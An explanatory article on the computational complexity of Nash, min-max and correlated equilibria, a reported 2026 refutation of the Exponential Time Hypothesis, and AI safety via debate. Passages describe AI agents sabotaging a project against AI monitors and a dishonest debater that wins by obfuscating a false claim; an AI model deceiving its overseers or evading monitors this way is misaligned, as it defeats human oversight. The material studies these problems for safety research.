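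Listing and inspecting every equilibrium of a large game is impractical. Deciding whether some equilibrium uses a given action with positive probability is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. If the action is dangerous, there is no known efficient method that can confirm, in every game, that no equilibrium uses it.

### Search problems that always have a solution

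Finding just one equilibrium, with no further conditions, is a different kind of problem because Nash's theorem guarantees that one exists. In satisfiability, a typical NP-complete problem, the task is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, or report that there are none. Its difficulty depends on the possibility that no solution exists.

Nimrod Megiddo used this contrast to argue that finding an equilibrium is unlikely to be NP-hard. If it were, an efficient translation could turn every formula into a game, and every equilibrium of that game back into either a satisfying assignment or a correct report that none exists. Because every game has an equilibrium, every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. The equilibrium would serve as the proof, since anyone could check it and translate it back. Complexity theorists doubt that such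 short proofs always exist.

In a total search problem, every instance has a solution and a proposed solution is quick to check. Factoring whole numbers is an example. In the 1990s Christos Papadimitriou sorted such problems by the argument that proves a solution exists. For problems in the class PLS (polynomial local search), a solution exists because a process that improves some score at every step must stop if there are finitely many states. For problems in PPAD, one exists because a directed path with a start must have an end.

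The defining problem of PPAD is End-of-the-Line. An instance might involve a graph with 2^100 vertices, each named by a string of 100 bits. This graph is too large to store, but two small circuits can describe it. Given a vertex, circuit S outputs a candidate for the next vertex and circuit P outputs a candidate for the previous one. There is an edge from u to v only if S outputs v when given u and P outputs u when given v. Every vertex then has at most one edge in and one edge out, so the graph consists of separate paths and loops. The all-zeros vertex has an edge out but none in.

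The path from the all-zeros vertex can't return to a vertex it has already visited, because that vertex would need a second edge in. There are finitely many vertices, so the path must end. The task is to find the end of any path, or the start of any path other than this one. Checking an answer takes a few runs of the circuits, but following the path could take about 1.3 × 10^30 steps, or 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. A particular pair of circuits may allow a shortcut, but nobody knows an efficient method that works for every pair.

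PPAD is the class of problems that can be efficiently translated into End-of-the-Line. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if End-of-the-Line can also be efficiently translated into it. Daskalakis and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for hardness is a little weaker for PPAD-complete problems than for NP-complete ones. If P = NP, then PPAD is easy too, but PPAD could be easy even if P and NP differ. They base their case for hardness on decades of failed attempts to efficiently solve problems in the class, such as computing Brouwer fixed points.

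### From equilibria to paths and back

The main theorem of Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou is that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Specifically, the problem is to find an ε-equilibrium, given the payoffs and ε. They allow an error of ε because some games with three or more players have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, which no computer can write out in full.

The proof that finding an equilibrium lies in PPAD first uses Nash's map to turn the game into a Brouwer problem. For a function F on a square, the proof divides the square into tiny triangles and colours each corner red, yellow or blue according to the direction in which F moves it. If a triangle has all three colours, F moves its corners in conflicting directions. Because F can't change abruptly, it must barely move any of them, so each corner is an approximate fixed point.

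Such a triangle can be found by following a path. A side of a triangle is a door if one end is red and the other yellow. A triangle with a blue corner has at most one door, and any other triangle has two or none. F can't move points out of the square, which restricts the colours along the border, and the construction can ensure that the border has exactly one door. A walk that enters there and leaves each triangle by its other door never revisits a triangle and never leaves the square, so it must end in a triangle with only one door, which has all three colours. The triangles are the vertices of an End-of-the-Line graph, and evaluating F shows which triangle comes next.

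The opposite direction is harder because it requires turning an arbitrary End-of-the-Line graph into a game. The researchers lay out the graph's paths as thin tubes in a cube and define a function that moves every point noticeably, except near the tube ends that solve the original problem. They then build a circuit that computes this function and replace each arithmetic gate with a few players whose probabilities of choosing "on" represent numbers.

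Multiplication, for example, uses three players who choose "on" with probabilities X, Y and Z, and a fourth player, the mediator. The mediator's payoff is X·Y for choosing "off" and Z for choosing "on", and the third player is rewarded for doing the opposite of the mediator. If Z were greater than X·Y, the mediator would choose "on" and the third player would choose "off", making Z equal to 0, a contradiction. If Z were less than X·Y, the choices would be reversed and Z would equal 1, which is also a contradiction because X·Y cannot exceed 1. Z must therefore equal X·Y at equilibrium. Feeding the circuit's output back into its input forces every equilibrium to encode a fixed point.

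A gadget that compares two numbers gives an arbitrary answer when they are equal. This flaw is unavoidable, because with a perfect comparator one could build a game that has no equilibrium, which would contradict Nash's theorem. The researchers work around it by computing the function at many nearby points and averaging the results.

The game now has many players, and the last step replaces them with three "lawyers", each choosing on behalf of many small clients. A high-stakes side game of rock-paper-scissors stops the lawyers from neglecting their less profitable clients. A few months later, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng noticed that the construction didn't need to multiply two variable quantities, which let them reduce the number of players to two. With Shang-Hua Teng, they also proved that the problem remains hard when ε shrinks only polynomially with the size of the game. So unless P = PPAD,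 no algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in both the game's size and 1/ε.

These are worst-case results. The hard games are built from circuit gadgets, and a real market or traffic system may be much easier to solve. Zero-sum games are easy, and efficient approximation methods exist for "anonymous" games, in which payoffs depend on how many players choose each action, not on which players do. Someone who relies on an equilibrium in a particular application can therefore address the hardness result by showing that the game belongs to an easy class, which Nash's theorem alone doesn't establish.

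### Will the players get there eventually?

Economists often reply to such results with an argument that Biggar and colleagues summarise as "despite all, the players will eventually get there". People, firms or learning algorithms might reach an equilibrium by adjusting to each other, without anyone computing it in advance. A claim about behaviour at equilibrium would then describe how they end up behaving, but it would not apply to players who never reach one.

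To test this reply, we can define the adjustment process as a learning dynamic, a rule that gives the direction in which the players move next from every combination of mixed strategies. Biggar and colleagues require each step to be quick to compute, since otherwise real players couldn't follow the rule. They don't limit the number of steps, which makes the test easier for the economists' reply to pass. Even so, after more than seventy years of work, no known dynamic with quick steps reaches an equilibrium in every game from every starting point.

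In 2023 Jason Milionis and colleagues proved that, for one game with three actions per player, no dynamic converges globally to the equilibria. Global convergence is a strong condition here. It requires every equilibrium to be a resting point, and it requires a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls with every step until play reaches an equilibrium. This function must take the same value at all equilibria that are connected to each other. The game is also degenerate, which means that some mixed strategy using k actions has more than k best replies. Almost every small change to the payoffs removes such ties.

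Biggar and colleagues show that convergent dynamics do exist for every nondegenerate game. The simplest picks one equilibrium and moves the players straight towards it from wherever they are. The paper proves that the players in effect need to know this equilibrium before they start. A single step gives a direction, the equilibrium lies somewhere along that line, and the researchers found an efficient algorithm for finding any equilibrium on a given line. So if the steps of this dynamic were quick to compute for all games, anyone could find equilibria efficiently, and P would equal PPAD.

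Another construction divides the space of strategies into regions, each with its own equilibrium as a destination, rather than sending everyone to one place. It relies on nondegenerate games having an odd number of equilibria. It blends the directions near the boundaries to keep the motion continuous. Every step points straight at the equilibrium if the game has only one, but if it has several, the blending deflects nearly every step so that the line of motion misses all of them. Computing one step from a random starting point would therefore reveal whether the game has more than one equilibrium, which is an NP-hard question. If steps could be computed efficiently, NP would equal RP, the class of problems that efficient randomised algorithms can solve with errors in one direction only.

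Biggar and colleagues then prove a result that applies beyond these two constructions. Suppose a convergent dynamic has steps and a Lyapunov function that are both quick to compute. Each step improves the function's value, so finding an equilibrium becomes a local-search problem and falls into PLS. All of PPAD would then lie inside PLS, and PPAD would equal CLS, the class of problems that belong to both. Most experts think PPAD and CLS differ. If they differ, no such dynamic can have an easily computed Lyapunov function for every game. Engineers use these functions to certify that a system will settle down, so the theorem matters even to someone who believes a good learning dynamic exists.

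The remaining conjecture is that if some dynamic whose steps can be computed quickly converges to equilibrium in every game, then P = PPAD. This is hard to prove because the dynamic might need exponentially many steps, and then its existence wouldn't contradict the hardness of finding equilibria. Biggar and colleagues also show that one natural type of proof can't work, in which the prover only asks for the dynamic's next step from a limited number of points. An opponent can answer each time with a tiny step of the Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamic, which the prover could have computed without help, and later extend the answers into a dynamic that converges. A proof would therefore have to use more than these answers.

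The economists' reply hasn't been refuted, but no general theorem supports it. Biggar and colleagues would prefer to stop using the equilibrium as the prediction and study where a standard learning process leads, including any cycles. They suggest the replicator dynamic, in which actions that earn more than average become more common. This seems the more useful question for someone deploying several learning systems together, because it concerns a process that could run in practice. The method is unfinished, because they only conjecture that an efficient algorithm can describe the possible outcomes.

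### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training is also a game that developers try to solve by letting both sides learn. One side adjusts a network's weights x to reduce the network's error f(x, y), while the other adjusts the inputs y to increase it. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) lists adversarial training among the uses of min-max optimisation, along with some alignment methods and generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another learns to detect it.

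If f is convex in x and concave in y, efficient methods find the solution. With neural networks, f is usually neither, so theorists settle for an approximate stationary point, where neither side can gain much to first order by changing its own variables. Such a point always exists when x and y are confined to a cube. The proof again uses Brouwer's theorem, applied to the map that takes one gradient step for each side.

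In ordinary training, small enough gradient steps keep reducing the loss, so the process can't go round in circles. Training against an adversary has no such guarantee. Suppose f(x, y) = xy, and one player changes x to lower f while the other changes y to raise it. The only resting point is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, each step rotates (x, y) around that point and multiplies the distance from it by √1.01. After 100 steps, they are about 1.64 times as far away as at the start. In this simple case, they converge if they use a better update rule in which each player first looks one step ahead.

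Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved that no efficient fix works in general unless P = PPAD. Earlier hardness proofs needed a constraint linking the two players' choices, but theirs lets each player choose freely within a cube. Their proof used complicated functions, so simple ones might still have been easy. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, June 2026) showed that even quadratic polynomials are hard when each variable appears in at most three terms and the permitted error shrinks only polynomially.

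This was hard to prove because the usual technique for general games makes one player imitate the other. In a zero-sum game, if one player gains by moving closer, the other gains by moving away. The proof therefore combines two PPAD-hard problems. At any stationary point, either the players' variables correctly simulate a circuit, which solves one problem, or the simulation fails somewhere, which gives a solution to the other.

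*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) shows that algorithms which learn about f only by querying it at chosen points need exponentially many queries in the worst case. The result doesn't depend on any assumption about PPAD, and it rules out any efficient general method that works like gradient descent.

Adversarial training may still work on the networks people actually train, whose loss functions may be far from the worst case. But a developer can't assume that training has reached an equilibrium just because one exists. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that, in practice, alternating gradient steps can cycle or stop at points with no equilibrium guarantee. Even a true stationary point would be weak evidence of safety, because it means only that the attacker can't gain much by small changes to the attack. A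 very different attack might still succeed, so developers have to test the network against such attacks directly.

The quadratic result also applies to contests between teams. Suppose two AI monitors try to stop two AI agents from sabotaging a project. The members of each team share a goal but make their random choices independently. If each team could coordinate perfectly, it would count as one player, and linear programming would solve the game. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) shows that without such coordination, finding an equilibrium is as hard as in general games, even with only two players on each side.

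| Team sizes | Finding a Nash equilibrium | Error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | Polynomial time | None |
| 2 or more against 1 | CLS-complete | Exponentially small |
| 2 or more against 2 or more | PPAD-complete | Polynomially small |

In 2023, Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis found that some natural learning algorithms fail to converge in two-against-two games. Anagnostides and colleagues later offered their own theorem as an explanation.

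### Correlated equilibrium

The cars at the crossing could do better with a traffic light. In 1974 Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium, in which a trusted mediator draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player only its own action. It is an equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. A light that gives each car green half the time is such an equilibrium, and the cars never crash.

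Correlated equilibria are easier to compute because the conditions on them are linear. Let q be the probability that the mediator tells both cars to go, r that only the first goes, s that only the second goes, and t that both wait. A car told to go must do at least as well by going as by waiting, so r ≥ 9q and s ≥ 9q. A car told to wait mustn't gain by going, so t ≤ 9s and t ≤ 9r. A linear program can find the best and worst solutions to these inequalities. Since the four probabilities add up to 1, q is at most 1/19, so the cars crash in at most 5.3% of meetings in any correlated equilibrium of this game.

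Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium in which the players choose independently, so the bound holds whichever of the crossing's three Nash equilibria the cars reach. Checking it takes little computation. The same method works for any finite game whose payoff table is small enough to write down.

Players can also learn to play a correlated equilibrium without a mediator. A player's swap regret is the most it could have gained in hindsight by consistently replacing each action with some other action. If neither car's swap regret exceeds ε per meeting, the inequalities above hold up to an error of ε, and the cars crash in at most (1 + 2ε)/19 of their meetings. With ε = 0.05 this bound is 5.8%, which would be a terrible crash rate. Efficient algorithms keep swap regret low in finite games with few actions, and a developer who uses one on both cars can calculate the bound before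 either car has driven.

For a long time it was unclear how far this advantage extends. In poker or network routing, the number of complete strategies grows exponentially with the size of the game's description, and so does the linear program. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies concave games, a broad class in which each player chooses a point from a convex set and has a payoff that is concave in that choice. The best learning methods for these games need a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε, where ε is the error, so halving the error roughly squares the number of rounds. The paper proves that any learning algorithm needs a number of rounds exponential in the dimension to bring swap regret below a certain polynomially small level.

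Computing a correlated equilibrium can also be hard. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, October 2026) proves that it is PPAD-hard even in two-player concave games with quadratic payoffs. The proof uses a game in which one player wants x to be close to y and the other wants y to be close to f(x). At a Nash equilibrium x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point of f. A correlated equilibrium yields only a "fixed set", a finite set in which each point is an average of values that f takes on the set. If f rotates a disc by 120 degrees, any three points that it carries into one another form a fixed set, even if they are far from the centre, which is the only fixed point.

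That is no easier to find than an approximate fixed point, although it looks much easier. The researchers show this by slowing f down, so that each point moves only a small fraction of the way towards its image. A loop of a few points must then fit into a tiny region, where f displaces all the points by nearly the same amount. The displacements around a loop add up to zero, so each must be close to zero, and every point on the loop is nearly a fixed point of the original f. Running several slowed copies at different speeds extends the argument from loops to all fixed sets.

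The theorem applies only when the equilibrium must mix a limited number of strategy combinations relative to the required accuracy. With about 1/ε points, applying f repeatedly gives a fixed set with error ε. For games whose strategy sets are given by explicit linear inequalities and whose payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, hardness at polynomially small error also depends on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has announced a proof of this conjecture. The complexity of computing a correlated equilibrium is still open for games played in turns with hidden information, such as poker.

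Researchers can get efficient algorithms by weakening the definition of equilibrium. One weaker version requires only that no player can gain by applying a linear transformation to its recommended strategy, and it can be computed in polynomial time even in concave games. However, a player might still gain from a nonlinear deviation, and it is risky to assume that a capable AI system won't look for one.

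## How firm a hardness barrier is: the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The hardness results for equilibria are conditional as well as worst-case. They have the form "if assumption A holds, no algorithm solves every instance within time T", because nobody has proved that any problem in PPAD, or even in NP, requires more than polynomial time. In October 2026 the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the most widely used assumptions in complexity theory, turned out to be false, which bears on how far such barriers can be trusted.

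### How fast can anyone find an approximate equilibrium?

Suppose two players have n actions each, with payoffs between 0 and 1, and an ε-equilibrium with a fixed ε such as 0.1 is good enough. In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta gave an algorithm for this based on an existence proof by sampling, much like Shannon's. Starting from any exact equilibrium, they draw k actions at random from each player's mixed strategy and let each player choose uniformly from their own sample. An action's average payoff against the opponent's sample is then off by about 1/√k. If k is of the order of (log n)/ε², all the payoffs are accurate enough at once with positive probability, so some pair of short lists must be an ε-equilibrium. The algorithm tries every pair of lists and checks each one, so it doesn't need to know the exact equilibrium.

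There are about n^k lists, so the time is n^O(log n). This is called quasi-polynomial because it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2^n. This is still too slow to be practical. With 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1, each list has about 700 entries before any constant factor, and there are more than 10^400 lists.

Polynomial-time algorithms exist for larger errors. For two players, the best guarantee cited in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an error of about 0.31. A player might therefore still gain almost a third of the payoff range by deviating.

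Two lower bounds, which rest on different assumptions, suggest that n^(log n) is roughly the best possible running time for small errors. In *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium in n^o(log n)-time breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, Braverman, Ko and Weinstein studied the search for an approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the best available. They assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture about 3-SAT that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can be set so that every clause is true, where each clause lists up to three alternatives, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". Trying every assignment to n variables takes about 2^n steps. ETH states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

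Rubinstein (2017) explains in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* that a formula with n variables translates into a much larger game, with about N = 2^√n actions. An algorithm that takes N^(log N) steps on the game then takes 2^(√n × √n) = 2^n steps on the formula, which is no better than brute force. An algorithm much faster than N^(log N) would have contradicted ETH.

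This method doesn't work for finding just any approximate equilibrium, for Megiddo's reason that one always exists. In the full-length paper of the same title, Rubinstein (2016) therefore started from End-of-the-Line and assumed "ETH for PPAD". This separate hypothesis states that End-of-the-Line takes time 2^n, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, where n is the size of the two circuits. Under it, finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game takes roughly N^(log N) steps for some fixed ε. Deng and colleagues extended this in October 2026 to every fixed error below 1, provided the game has enough players. (With an error of 1, any strategies at all would qualify.)

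### The refutation

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm, discovered by its AI, that solves k-SAT for every fixed k in time

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)),

apart from a polynomial factor. The fraction (log log n)/√(log n) shrinks to zero as n grows, so for every constant c the running time eventually drops below 2^(cn), and ETH is false. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports that OpenAI also supplied a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, of a slightly weaker bound. Anthropic released its own refutation, and within days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. A month later, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass needed only 18 pages for a self-contained one.

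Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, use a small example to explain one version of OpenAI's algorithm, which counts the satisfying assignments and so also determines whether any exist. The example has two clauses, "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃", and five of the eight possible assignments satisfy both. Because the clauses share x₂, counting the solutions of each clause separately and multiplying does not work.

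The algorithm replaces x₂ in the second clause with the blend (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃, where T is a number it can vary. With the clauses written as polynomials, the solution count becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only x₃, so the problem splits into two independent parts with three solutions and one solution, giving a count of 3 × 1 = 3. The algorithm uses this count and the slope there, −2, to extend the line back to T = 0, where the formula is the original one, and gets 5.

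For a large formula, the line becomes a curve of high degree, and the algorithm needs several values of T at which the formula nearly splits into small groups. The links that remain between groups add computation, and so do the slopes, because the split holds only at the exact value of T. OpenAI's best bound comes from a different method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.

### An algorithm nobody can use

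OpenAI's paper leaves a constant C in the exponent unspecified. Dias and Lima calculate that if C is 2, the general bound beats trying every assignment only for formulas with more than about 10^32 variables. If C is 3 the figure is 10^126, and if C is 10 it is 10^3517. They also trace the constants through the proof for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, and find that it guarantees no gain over trying every assignment until the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

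Anthropic's paper notes that its clause-based bound beats brute force only beyond about 2^8,000 clauses. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, compared the algorithm with the best earlier ones, which are much faster than brute force, and then improved it.

| Algorithm | Formulas | Compared with | Size at which the bound wins |
|---|---|---|---|
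| OpenAI's | Limited clauses per variable | Brute force | Over 2^(10^9) variables and clauses |
| Anthropic's | As many clauses as variables | Brute force | About 2^8,000 clauses |
| Anthropic's | As many clauses as variables | Best earlier algorithms | 2^33,858 clauses |
| Majdoddin's improved version | As many clauses as variables | Best earlier algorithms | About 2^420 clauses |
| Anthropic's | All 3-SAT formulas | Best earlier algorithms | 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables |
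| Majdoddin's improved version | All 3-SAT formulas | Best earlier algorithms | 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables (estimate) |

The observable universe contains about 10^80 (2^266) atoms, so nobody could write down a formula of even the smallest size in the table. OpenAI's algorithm doesn't run faster than its proof guarantees, as some algorithms do. Majdoddin cites a calculation by Szeider that both versions try every assignment when the formula has fewer than 2^131,071 variables. Better constants won't solve the problem either, because Majdoddin proves that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can achieve a speedup on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables.

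Someone with an actual formula to solve is therefore no better off than if OpenAI had proved that a fast algorithm exists without giving one. The refutation is explicit and machine-checked, and would satisfy any constructive mathematician, but it has the same practical defect as Levin's universal search. Engineers routinely solve industrial formulas with millions of variables using programs whose worst-case guarantees are poor. They care less about whether a proof is constructive than about how long the construction takes.

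### Which lower bounds lost their premise

The refutation removed the premise of Braverman and colleagues' lower bound for near-best equilibria, and of ETH-based bounds for related problems, such as deciding what information to reveal to the players of a zero-sum game. But Fortnow points out that a false hypothesis can have true consequences. The proof translates formulas into games, so a faster way to solve formulas doesn't produce a faster way to find equilibria. The near-best problem may be exactly as hard as everyone thought, but the proof no longer shows that it is.

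Many of the hardness bounds based on ETH may be recoverable. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. In one equivalent form, it states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−δ)) for any constant δ > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because they divide the exponent by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n. Brunner and colleagues show that many ETH-based bounds still hold under the older hypothesis, with a tiny loss in the exponent.

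Their theorem also covers translations that take subexponential time, like the one from formulas to games, so it should still rule out algorithms that find near-best equilibria in N^((log N)^(1−δ)) steps. This is an inference, since equilibria are not among their examples. It also depends on the replacement hypothesis, which *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) calls "weak ETH" and describes as open to debate among theorists. Brunner and colleagues list weaker hypotheses to use if this one fails too.

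Fortnow also points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for NP problems in general. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem still take about 2^n steps, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for problems whose solution must be a connected set of points in a network. The natural translation needs about n log n variables, so the exponent in the new running time becomes about n√(log n) log log n. This is larger than n, so solving these problems through 3-SAT is slower than brute force.

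Rubinstein's lower bound for arbitrary approximate equilibria assumes ETH for PPAD. Deng and colleagues note that the refutations don't directly contradict this hypothesis, because its wording already allows for logarithmic savings in the exponent. This allowance looks narrow. An End-of-the-Line instance can be written as a 3-SAT formula whose size is proportional to the number of gates in its circuits, so the new algorithms solve it in time subexponential in the number of gates. A stricter hypothesis, that solving an instance with g gates takes 2^(cg) steps, would now be false. This is an inference from the running time, as is the conclusion that the assumption P ≠ PPAD is unaffected, since the new algorithms are nowhere near polynomial. The PPAD-completeness results for equilibria rely only on that weaker assumption. Rubinstein's theorem that some n-player games require exponentially many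 payoff queries is unconditional.

But the reasons for believing ETH for PPAD are weaker than they were. Rubinstein gave two in 2016. One was that algorithms that can only query the circuits need exponential time. This remains true, but it doesn't constrain algorithms that read the circuits themselves, and the new algorithms get their advantage from reading the clauses. The other was that researchers widely relied on ordinary ETH.

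ETH was one of three hardness assumptions refuted within about a month. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), William Gasarch published a note from two years earlier on why people believed them. For each, the main reason was that many researchers had looked for a faster algorithm and failed. The other two assumptions concerned finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, where the exponent in the running time fell from 2 to 1.9992, and finding shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, where it fell from 3 to 2.9995.

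Daskalakis and colleagues' case for the hardness of PPAD also rests on decades of failed attempts to find an efficient algorithm. The hardness of PPAD is probably a safer assumption than the three that were refuted, because each of those specified an exact growth rate and a slightly faster algorithm was enough to refute it, whereas proving P = PPAD would take a polynomial-time algorithm. Still, failed attempts by human researchers have turned out to be weaker evidence than most of the field thought.

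### Relying on hardness in a safety argument

A safety researcher might cite a hardness result as a warning that developers can't count on finding some object, such as an equilibrium or a safe policy. The warning applies to methods meant to work on every instance, but typical instances may be easier than the worst ones. For example, *On Super Strong ETH*, by Vyas and Williams, gives an algorithm for random k-SAT formulas that is faster than Super Strong ETH allows for the worst case. Structure can also make instances easier. If each clause shares variables only with its neighbours in a chain, a program can count the solutions in time linear in the chain's length.

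Relaxing the goal can also remove the difficulty. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) studies circuits whose outputs feed back into their inputs, like those used to prove that finding Nash equilibria is hard. Finding consistent values for such a circuit is PPAD-complete if each gate may be off by any fixed amount below 1/6, but takes polynomial time if the allowed error is 1/6 or more. Whether an error of 1/6 is tolerable depends on the application.

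Using hardness as protection is riskier, for example by arguing that an AI system can't find a harmful strategy because computing one is intractable. That argument requires the particular instance to be hard at its actual size, which worst-case theorems don't establish. ETH wouldn't have established it even if true, because it asserted only that some constant c exists. If c were 1/1,000, ETH would have guaranteed only 2^10 steps for a formula with 10,000 variables.

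The argument also depends on an assumption that may be false. The usual evidence for such an assumption is that people have failed to find a fast algorithm, and in October 2026 AI systems found algorithms that people had missed. A developer who still relies on hardness should at least state the assumption and the instance size, so that others know which safety claims to withdraw if the assumption proves false.

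## Debate between AI systems: an honest equilibrium and the problem of reaching it

In debate, two AI models argue about a question before a less capable judge, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. The models take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. The game is finite and zero-sum, so by von Neumann's theorem both players have optimal strategies. The hope is that these strategies are honest, because a dishonest model has to defend false statements against an opponent equally good at finding mistakes.

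*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One model submits a large change to a program, and the other objects that a function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step, a call to a library. In the end they disagree only about which version of the library runs in production, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

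### What a judge can settle at optimal play

A judge whose computing time is polynomial in the length of the question can settle problems in P without help. If an adviser supplies proofs to check, the judge can also confirm "yes" answers to problems in NP. Irving and colleagues proved that with two debaters who play optimally, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

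Suppose a board game lasts 100 moves, with two options at each move, and the question is whether the first player can force a win. Answering this by brute force means examining 2^100 lines of play. But if two perfect players play the game once, the one who can force a win will win, so a judge only has to follow 100 moves and check the final position. Every PSPACE problem can be translated efficiently into a game of this kind.

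The theorem describes optimal play. A perfect strategy exists, and working backwards from all the final positions would find it, but nobody could finish that calculation for 2^100 positions. If the debaters are good but not perfect, the result of one game is evidence about who had the better position, but it isn't proof.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debaters with limited computing power can fail even when both know the right answer. For example, the Miller-Rabin test quickly shows that a 600-digit product of two 300-digit primes isn't prime, but no published algorithm for ordinary computers can find its factors in a reasonable time.

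A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It splits the possible divisors, up to the square root, into ten ranges and states that none of the ranges contains a divisor. Both debaters know that one of these ten statements is false, but neither can find out which. The honest debater has to choose one to dispute, and the dishonest debater then splits that range into ten again, and so on. An honest debater who chooses at random has about one chance in 10^300 of picking the range that contains the divisor at every step.

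An honest winning strategy exists, choosing the range that contains the smaller prime every time, but carrying it out requires factoring the number. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after it had come up in debates between people.

An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by not splitting the argument into parts. The honest debater needs only polynomial computation, even against an opponent with exponential resources. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people can check. In the software example, the first model would have to document how every piece of the code works.

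### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a protocol that keeps the splitting but changes the second debater's task. The first debater is now the prover and the second the estimator, and their game is zero-sum.

1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward if an answer drawn at random with that probability matches its own.
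2. The prover states whether the estimator's probability is too high, about right or too low. It then splits the question into a few subclaims that together determine the answer.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted program draws one combination at random and works out the answer that it implies, 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the prover said "too low", it gains this answer minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it loses that amount.
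5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with that subclaim as the question and with higher stakes. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

In the factoring example, the estimator runs the Miller-Rabin test and assigns a probability of almost zero to "the number is prime". When the prover presents its ten ranges, the estimator treats exactly one of the ten statements as false, with each equally likely to be the false one. This is consistent with its first answer, so the prover gains nothing by comparing the two. Each statement therefore has a 0.9 probability of being true. Suppose the prover picks one and argues that 0.9 is too low, and the judge can check the statement. The prover gains 0.1 if the statement is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so its average gain is zero.

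A prover that could find the divisor would pick the right range, answer "too high" and gain 0.9. But the estimator may consult copies of the prover while working out its probabilities, so it could find the divisor too. The estimator doesn't need to know which statement is false, as long as no small computation that calls the prover can tell the true answers from random draws at the estimator's probabilities, on average over many questions. The prover's rewards are results of such computations, so they stay close to zero.

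### The theorem and its assumptions

An honest prover must also be able to win, which requires a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its subclaims produce an error of at most ρε in the conclusion. If two thirds of the studies on a drug find it effective, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 10, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 10% chance of error in the conclusion.

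Suppose ρ is 2 and the estimator's probability for a claim is off by 0.4. If it then gives accurate probabilities for the subclaims, they contradict its earlier figure, and the prover earns a reward for pointing out the inconsistency. To stay consistent, the estimator must be off by at least 0.2 on some subclaim, which the prover can choose for the next round. The stakes are multiplied by ρ each round, so an error of 0.2 there is penalised as much as an error of 0.4 in the round before. The estimator therefore gains nothing by delaying the correction, and the human judgement at the end of the debate exposes any remaining error.

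For an argument with d levels of subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds on the prover's average payoff:

- A prover that can correctly answer every subclaim of a ρ-stable argument can secure at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however much computing power the estimator has.
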